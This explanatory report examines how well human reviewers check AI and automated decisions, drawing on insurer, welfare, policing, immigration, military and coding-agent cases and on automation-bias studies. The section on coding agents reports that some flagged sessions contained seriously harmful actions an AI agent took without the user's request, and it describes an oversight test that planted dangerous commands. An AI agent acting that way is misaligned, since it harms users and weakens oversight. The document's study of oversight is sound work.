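In mid-2025, the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,993 people in 105 countries whether their organizations had defined processes for deciding how and when a person must check a model's outputs. Among the roughly 6% of respondents whose organizations got the most value from AI, 65% said yes, compared with 23% of the others. That works out to about one in four overall.

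Well-run companies may be better both at setting review rules and at profiting from AI, so these figures don't show that the rules make AI more profitable. A "defined process" may also be unwritten, and respondents described their employers from memory. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in finding that most companies could manage AI better.

In a July 2024 McKinsey survey of 1,491 people, 27% of those whose organizations used generative AI said that employees reviewed everything it produced before use. A similar share said that employees checked a fifth of the output or less. McKinsey didn't ask what kind of output this was. This matters because a company that checks every legal letter but few meeting summaries may have better rules than one that checks half of each.

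There is even less evidence on whether companies' rules work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of technical and organizational controls on AI, including checks that can block a model from going into use. Many of the studies proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic working conditions or over a long period.

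## How often do reviewers change what the AI decided?

Surveys suggest that most organizations check what their AI systems produce. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites UK government research in which 84% of AI adopters said they checked outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. Far fewer organizations have published records of what their reviewers did, and much of what is public comes from leaks and lawsuits. These records usually show how long reviews took or how often reviewers overrode the software. In the best-known cases, reviews were very short or overrides were very rare, but neither fact alone shows how many errors reviewers missed.

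### Why a low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping

Reviewers change some outputs that are wrong and some that are right. With p (the share of wrong outputs), d (the catch rate) and f (the share of right outputs wrongly overturned) as in the earlier formula:

override rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A perfect reviewer and one who overturns 5% of decisions at random have the same override rate:

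| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 500 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Overturns 5% at random | 25 | 475 | 5% | 950 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overturns 2% | 300 | 190 | 4.9% | 390 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 500 |

The random reviewer leaves the agency with almost twice as many errors as it would have without a reviewer. An employer that wants a record of overrides as evidence under Colorado's rules could get one from either kind of reviewer.

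A low override rate may simply mean that the software is good. If it is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a perfect reviewer changes only 0.5% of them. But once someone has separately measured the software's error rate (p), the override rate limits how high the catch rate (d) can be. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so d is at most the override rate divided by p. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers change 1% of its outputs, they catch at most a tenth of its errors.

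### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The most widely quoted review time comes from the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which is much simpler than today's AI:

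1. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it considered each test or procedure acceptable.
2. Software compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis and flagged mismatches.
3. A doctor signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about 10 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. According to Cigna, the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial.

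Former Cigna employees said the doctors never saw patients' records. Cigna is right that comparing two codes doesn't take long, but codes can leave out facts that matter. A Cigna doctor refused coverage for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, as medically unnecessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found that the test had been justified.

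The documents count only denials, so they don't show how many flagged claims the doctors approved, if any. They help explain why the reviews were so short. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. For one nerve test, Cigna estimated that using PxDx would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than a full review would have cost. Many states required a doctor to review medical denials, and signing them in batches put a doctor's name on each one at little cost.

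Cigna's doctors had longer to review requests made before treatment. The company's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, 200 times as long, according to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do a good job in four minutes. Cigna told ProPublica that it expected its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently.

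Several states have since passed laws reserving such denials for clinicians. In the lawsuit, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits in 2025 but let them continue with claims that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and broke the state's unfair competition law. In their August *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients ask to represent a wider class by October 29, 2026, with other motions due by May 2027. The court has not decided how long the doctors actually spent or whether that was enough.

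### naviHealth's 1% target

UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth manages rehabilitation stays for Medicare Advantage patients and uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will need care. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projection, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an employee's average, some patients could stay longer, but only if others left early. With such a target, a low override rate would mainly show that staff were meeting the target.

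UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it, and that every case that might end in a denial is reviewed by one of about 122 physicians. In the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for the company's Optum business said that the tool helps families and care providers plan, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

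Both accounts could be true. A coordinator under pressure to match the prediction could refer patients to a physician as the predicted date approached. The physician would then make each decision, but the algorithm would have influenced which patients faced a possible denial and when.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023. They still claim that the company broke its contractual promise to have clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. These could show whether the 1% goal affected anyone's pay. The company must also produce its internal AI review board's documents on nH Predict.

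The court also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could have come from either naviHealth's staff or its algorithm, because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which provide some of this care. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) says that expert reports and the motions on whether the case can proceed as a class action were still to come in August 2026.

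### Job centers in Poland and domestic violence in Spain

Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Software sorted them into three profiles based on their answers in an interview, and the profile determined what help a job center could offer. People in the third profile, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, could get very little help. The government designed the tool to advise staff, who could change a profile. They did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures reported by Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues in a 2015 study for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

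If the software put even 5% of people in the wrong profile, staff corrected at most about 12% of those mistakes. Staff may have had more influence than this figure suggests, because they also recorded the answers and could have steered the result that way. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to set the rules on the data that profiling used. The government abolished the system in 2019.

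Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer another attack. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the victim gets. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the override rate doesn't cover cases in which the software overestimated the risk.

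The New York Times reported in 2024 that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women, VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. The review covered only women who were killed, and most women rated at those levels were not, so 55 out of 98 is not the system's error rate. But officers could have raised the level for any of the 55. The interior ministry defended VioGén and told the newspaper that killings are so rare that they are hard to predict. In January 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2, which no longer has the lowest risk level. This removes one way for officers to leave a victim with almost no protection, but it doesn't show whether they review the scores more closely.

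### The Home Office's accept button

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration case an official should consider next, and for what action. Privacy International obtained documents about the tool, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. According to a training manual, officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons. They could accept one without an explanation by clicking a button and confirming that other systems were up to date. The Home Office declined to tell the newspaper whether this difference encouraged officials to accept recommendations.

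The Home Office had given a fuller account of the tool to the data protection regulator, the ICO, which was handling a dispute over the release of the documents. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also says that no action follows an accepted recommendation until someone enters it in the main casework system, and that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application. None of this contradicts the manual. The ICO accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it was deciding a freedom of information case and did not examine how officials respond to recommendations in practice.

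It makes sense to ask officials why they reject a recommendation, because their answers can reveal faults in the rules. But if only rejections require a reason, accepting is quicker for an official with a long list of cases. The Home Office could instead ask for a short reason for every decision, or for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and rejections. Its annual checks take random samples of data from the tool's features and rules, which may reveal bad recommendations but won't necessarily show whether officials catch them. The notice doesn't give an acceptance rate.

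In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a tool for reviewing migrants' electronic tags. The group argues that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, according to Computer Weekly.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system used in the war in Gaza. The officers said it rated how likely people were to be militants and, early in the war, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the report, the military knew from an earlier check of a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

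The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers gave detailed and broadly consistent accounts, but they spoke anonymously, and neither side has published records that would settle the dispute.

If the officers are right, more time alone would not have made the check effective. Confirming that a target is a man can reveal that the system has marked a woman by mistake, but it would catch none of the cases where the man is a civilian with a militant's old phone.

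### Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command, so the companies that make them can count the answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users may reject a plan only because they want something different, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Since most commands are safe, 97% could be about the right approval rate.

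Anthropic tested whether reviewers would refuse a clearly dangerous command. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and once per session it replaced a permission request with such a command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

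An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Having a person review the 116 commands it missed would have helped very little, because the testers refused only 6 of them.

These results probably understate how careful developers are with their own work, since the testers had no database of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it would stop asking for so many approvals. The company doesn't report how often auto mode blocks safe commands, which is the f in the formula. But the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so developers could do several times better and still miss most of them.

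Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

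The 97% figure leaves out much unreviewed work, because a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewers who override often

Kentucky judges overruled risk scores much more often than Polish job center staff changed profiles. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without bail money the default for defendants whom a risk tool rated low or moderate risk, but judges could depart from that default. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that about 90% of defendants would have gone free immediately without paying if judges had always followed the tool, while about 29% actually did.

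Such overrides are hard to evaluate because if a judge jails someone whom the tool would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by comparing judges who had similar cases but released different shares of defendants. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it didn't have.

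In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, however, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that showing a judge the risk scores did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail. Following the algorithm alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, with or without its help. A court therefore has to test its own judges with its own tool before concluding from research elsewhere that they should override it less often.

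Hiring managers did not do well in the one large study of their overrides. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a job test to rate applicants for low-skilled service work green, yellow or red. Managers who more often hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one ended up with employees who left sooner. Length of stay isn't the only sign of a good employee, but if these managers had been spotting talent that the test missed, the people they chose should have stayed at least as long on average.

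Doctors overrode 53% of the medication warnings in a 2014 study of outpatient care by Karen Nanji and colleagues, and expert reviewers judged only about half of those overrides appropriate. Many of the warnings were unnecessary, but the doctors also dismissed important ones. Although the warnings came from fixed rules rather than AI, the result shows that a high override rate isn't enough to establish that reviewers are using good judgment.

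### How to tell careful review from rubber-stamping

An organization can start with review times, which it often already has. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word file takes 12 minutes to read, so an official who approves it in 40 seconds has not read all of it. But a short review can be legitimate if the reviewer only needs to know what is on one page. Long times prove little, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead. A doctor who signs 99 claims in one second each and spends two minutes on the hundredth averages about 2.2 seconds per claim.

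Results on appeal show that some decisions were wrong, but not how many. The Minnesota plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal naviHealth's denials win about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, appeals have shown about 0.18% of all denials to be wrong and left 99.8% untested, so they don't support the 90% error rate that some news reports gave for the algorithm. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably well below 90%, though it could still be high. Cigna also expected few appeals of its PxDx denials, from only 5% of patients. An insurer could learn much more by sending a random sample of unappealed denials to the independent reviewers who decide appeals.

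Those reviewers should not see the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision, since either could influence them. Suppose they disagree with 12% of a benefits agency's approved decisions. If two officials working separately on the same files disagree 10% of the time anyway, most of that 12% may reflect hard cases rather than missed errors.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about child abuse and neglect saw some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval, so they were not overriding at random.

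Organizations can get the same kind of evidence by planting errors. Airport security routinely adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. An insurer could mix claims with known answers into its doctors' queues, as long as nobody sends the resulting letters. If the doctors catch 60% of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%; with only 20 planted errors, the range is about 40% to 80%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a doctor who notices a hysterectomy claim for a man may still miss a refusal based on an outdated scan. The insurer should also include outputs it knows to be right and count how many the doctors overturn, because a doctor who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

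## Why do reviewers defer to AI, and what reduces it?

In experiments, even experienced professionals often follow AI advice that researchers have deliberately made wrong. Organizations can't easily detect this in their own past decisions, because they seldom know which AI outputs were wrong. Several of the obvious remedies help less than one would hope.

### How deference develops

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before employers had hiring software. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, and then leave a person to watch for failures. She noted that after about half an hour, even a motivated operator can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens.

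People with other work to do also pay less attention to whatever seems reliable. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that automation complacency appears mainly when someone has several tasks at once, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Paying less attention to a reliable tool can even be sensible. A claims officer with 80 files and a tool that is nearly always right will get more done by concentrating on the files the tool couldn't handle.

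An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* found that specialists reading breast scans fixed their gaze slightly less often when the AI had missed a cancer (0.44 times per second) than when they read without AI (0.47).

Errors become harder to notice as they become rarer. In a 2005 experiment that didn't involve AI, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to miss each mistake when an AI system is more accurate.

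A recommendation also anchors judgment, because a reviewer who has read "reject" starts from that answer. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

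Skills fade when people stop using them, which leaves reviewers less able to recognize a mistake. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centers adopted AI and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

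Finally, disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. An official may be able to accept a recommendation with one click, but to reject it they have to find evidence, perhaps write an explanation (as the Home Office required), and answer for the result if the AI was right.

### Wrong advice in medicine

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

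| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced group still got fewer than half of these scans right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals because the AI was simulated. The figures also don't show how well the radiologists would have done on the same scans without a suggestion.

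In the eye-tracking study, ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. Working alone, they recognized a median of 71% of the cancers the tool missed, but only 39% when they could see its output. When the tool flagged something harmless, they were right more often with it (39%) than without it (21%). The readers could examine a mark and dismiss it, but they had nothing to question where the tool left no mark. This was a small pilot study with far more AI errors than a clinic would see, but the same asymmetry could affect a fraud investigator whose software flags some transactions but not others.

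Language models are also persuasive because they explain wrong answers fluently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered answers, and the rest could consult answers with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 85% with the unaltered answers and 73% with the faulty ones, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

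Clinicians can do better than this in practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of software that reads heart tracings. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the mistake in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. That implies they rejected the rest, perhaps because they have long used this software and know where it tends to go wrong.

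### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A reviewer may also have to notice that a previously good system has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, of whom 18 were final-year medical students and the rest physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, and then made it fail in steps:

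1. In the first 10 cases, 90% of the advice was right.
2. In the next 10, 60% was right.
3. In the third 10, half was right.
4. In the last 10, all of it was wrong, and the picture of each sound came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block, when they were less accurate than the AI they were checking, to 58% in the last. Guessing would have produced about 50%. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of wrong advice they caught, although the mismatched pictures may have affected it.

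When asked afterward for their impressions, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 reported noticing the decline.

The trial also tested a popular remedy. Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their choice. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers were still about as good as at the start, so some participants had changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

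The task left out most of what a doctor would normally know about a patient, and the system failed much faster than a real one probably would. But a slower failure would be harder to notice, and a doctor on a ward has more distractions.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, University of Washington, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people recruited online chose candidates to interview. In each round, participants saw five applications. Four were from about equally qualified men, two white and two of another racial group, and the fifth was from an unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more men from one racial group than from the other.

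Without AI, participants favored white candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates for these jobs, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the other candidates. When the AI's bias was moderate, modeled on how real language models rank CVs, participants favored white candidates at close to the same rate as the AI. Hiring experience made no measurable difference. In some conditions, participants who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them.

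Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers excluded rounds in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. A better explanation is that a single shortlist gives little evidence of bias. Each participant saw only one round with the most extreme recommendations, and choosing two good white candidates over two other good candidates doesn't look unusual on its own. The pattern would be obvious to an analyst comparing hundreds of shortlists.

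Professionals in a European Commission experiment deferred less to AI but were no better at stopping discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The staff chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game that involved repaying money. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed. About a third of the staff had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favored men and, less strongly, Germans.

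The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair AI. Without AI, participants had favored women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians.

Yet participants often overruled both systems. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. They found that participants overruled the AI partly to favor the kinds of applicant they already preferred.

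The two experiments probably had different results because participants faced different choices. The American participants chose among four equally good candidates, so a recommendation could easily sway them. The European professionals compared people who differed in age, education and income, and had just written down which of these they cared about. In both experiments, what the AI favored affected whom people chose. An employer worried about discrimination would therefore do better to test and correct the tool than to rely on managers to resist it.

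### When people and AI do better together

A person and an AI can also do better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

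The result depended mainly on who was better at the task. If people were, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. If the AI was, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

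Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. This is a problem for human review as AI improves, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between set options, as most reviewers do, and did better when people created something, such as a text or an image.

The average may also understate what people can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind these results and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, so most participants had no way to discover when the AI was unreliable. Studies with feedback tended to report better combined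 human–AI results, but none randomly assigned people to receive it, and the estimates were uncertain. Many real reviewers also lack feedback; a recruiter, for example, seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

Sweden's MASAI trial is encouraging, though it did not test the AI by itself. A smaller study, *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, shows that AI assistance can correct some errors and introduce others. When junior physicians used a language model to classify deposits in neck arteries, their most common mistake fell from 88 instances to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong.

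Less-experienced reviewers often gain the most from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. Together with the mammogram results, this suggests that the doctors who benefit most from AI may be the least able to catch its mistakes.

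### Judging before seeing the output

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation should keep it from anchoring them, and some evidence supports this. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people deferred less to wrong AI advice when the design forced them to think before relying on it, although they liked those designs least. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which almost 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions. Doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

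Judging first failed most clearly in the heart-sound trial. Most participants had little experience, and the sounds were hard to classify, so they may have had too little confidence in their first answers to defend them. The skin study included experienced doctors, who were better able to recognize bad advice. Judging first probably works best for reviewers who can do the task well without AI.

First answers are also more useful if the organization records them and sends disagreements with the AI to someone else, instead of asking the same reviewer to reconsider. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, every correct first answer contradicted the AI. A hospital tracking disagreements would have seen them rise as the system failed, even though most participants didn't notice the failure.

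### Explanations

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, even though seeing the AI's reasons should help a reviewer spot a bad one. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Thomas Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the probability of each output, which is a sensible proposal but not a tested remedy.

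The skin study helps explain why the average effect is so small. For members of the public, explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest loss when it was wrong, about 21%. Experienced doctors could check an explanation against what they knew, and their accuracy held steady. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI advice alone to 82.7% with explanations, but 20 of them did worse.

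Feedback may matter as much as expertise. Berger and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the people got explanations without feedback, and tended to do better when they got both explanations and feedback. A loan officer who reads that "unstable income" lowered an applicant's score can't tell whether that is a good reason without learning whether similar borrowers repaid their loans.

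### Training and feedback

General training in AI gives reviewers only weak protection. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. The Commission's researchers warned people about the generic AI, but this did not make them follow it less.

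Bias training also has uncertain results. The University of Washington participants who took a test of unconscious associations before screening candidates were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

Letting people experience the system's failures is more promising. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully later, though this did not fully protect them from following wrong advice. An insurer could train its reviewers on real mistakes its claims software has made, which would teach them more about where to look for errors than a general course on bias.

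### Accountability

Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid. In a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but those who already felt responsible checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made these pilots careful, or careful pilots may have felt more responsible.

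Deference also depends on what reviewers are accountable for. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Holding such a reviewer responsible for speed or for following company policy could increase deference. Making the reviewer sign each decision adds little if nobody later checks whether the decision was right.

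### Planted errors and lighter caseloads

Planting errors may raise a reviewer's catch rate as well as measure it. In a 2007 study of visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets once targets became rare again. The practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless objects. Reviewers who practice on planted errors may therefore also overturn more correct outputs. The study tested image searches, so its results may not fully apply to reviewing medical records.

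Some evidence also supports giving reviewers lighter workloads. In experiments published in 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation poorly while doing other tasks, but well when monitoring was their only job. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey later had people screen X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Having less time hurt people's performance when they saw the computer's advice before inspecting the image, but not when they saw it afterward. In most conditions, though, the person and computer together did worse than the computer alone. Extra time therefore helps mainly when reviewers have something independent to check, such as the original documents.

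### What measured catch rates mean for a review requirement

In the net-gain formula's first example, with 5% of outputs wrong, $1,000 lost per error and $8 spent per review, the reviewer has to catch 54% of errors for review to break even. The table keeps those figures except where an experiment supplies a better one:

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Right outputs overturned | Net gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|
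| Heart-sound participants, last block | 58% | 2% (assumed) | $2 |
| Mammogram readers who saw the AI's output | 39% | 2% (assumed) | –$7.50 |
| The same readers without AI | 71% | 2% (assumed) | $8.50 |
| Very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study | 46% | 18% | –$153 |

The heart-sound participants barely justify their cost, and the mammogram readers don't justify theirs once they have seen the AI's output. These dollar amounts don't describe real hospitals, and the error rate in the experiments was far above 5%. Since rare errors are harder to notice, the same people might catch a smaller share of them in ordinary work.

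When the mammogram readers work independently, their review produces a gain instead of a loss, as long as they wrongly overrule no more than about 3% of the AI's correct outputs. They might well exceed that rate, so a disagreement should go to another person instead of automatically overturning the AI.

The radiologists in the 2023 study disagreed with so many correct suggestions that, at these costs, their review would save money only if the AI was wrong in at least about 29% of cases. This calculation understates the value of their review, because choosing a neighboring category on the rating scale counted as a mistake but might do a patient little harm. Review also becomes worthwhile at lower error rates if missing an error costs much more than overturning a correct output. If a missed error costs $20,000 and a mistaken reversal still costs $1,000, the same radiologists produce a net gain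 of about $279 per case, even if the AI is wrong only 5% of the time.

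## Do the criteria follow risk or legal liability?

A reviewer who catches few errors can still save an organization money by making it harder to sue. The organization's benefit from human review can therefore differ from the benefit to everyone affected.

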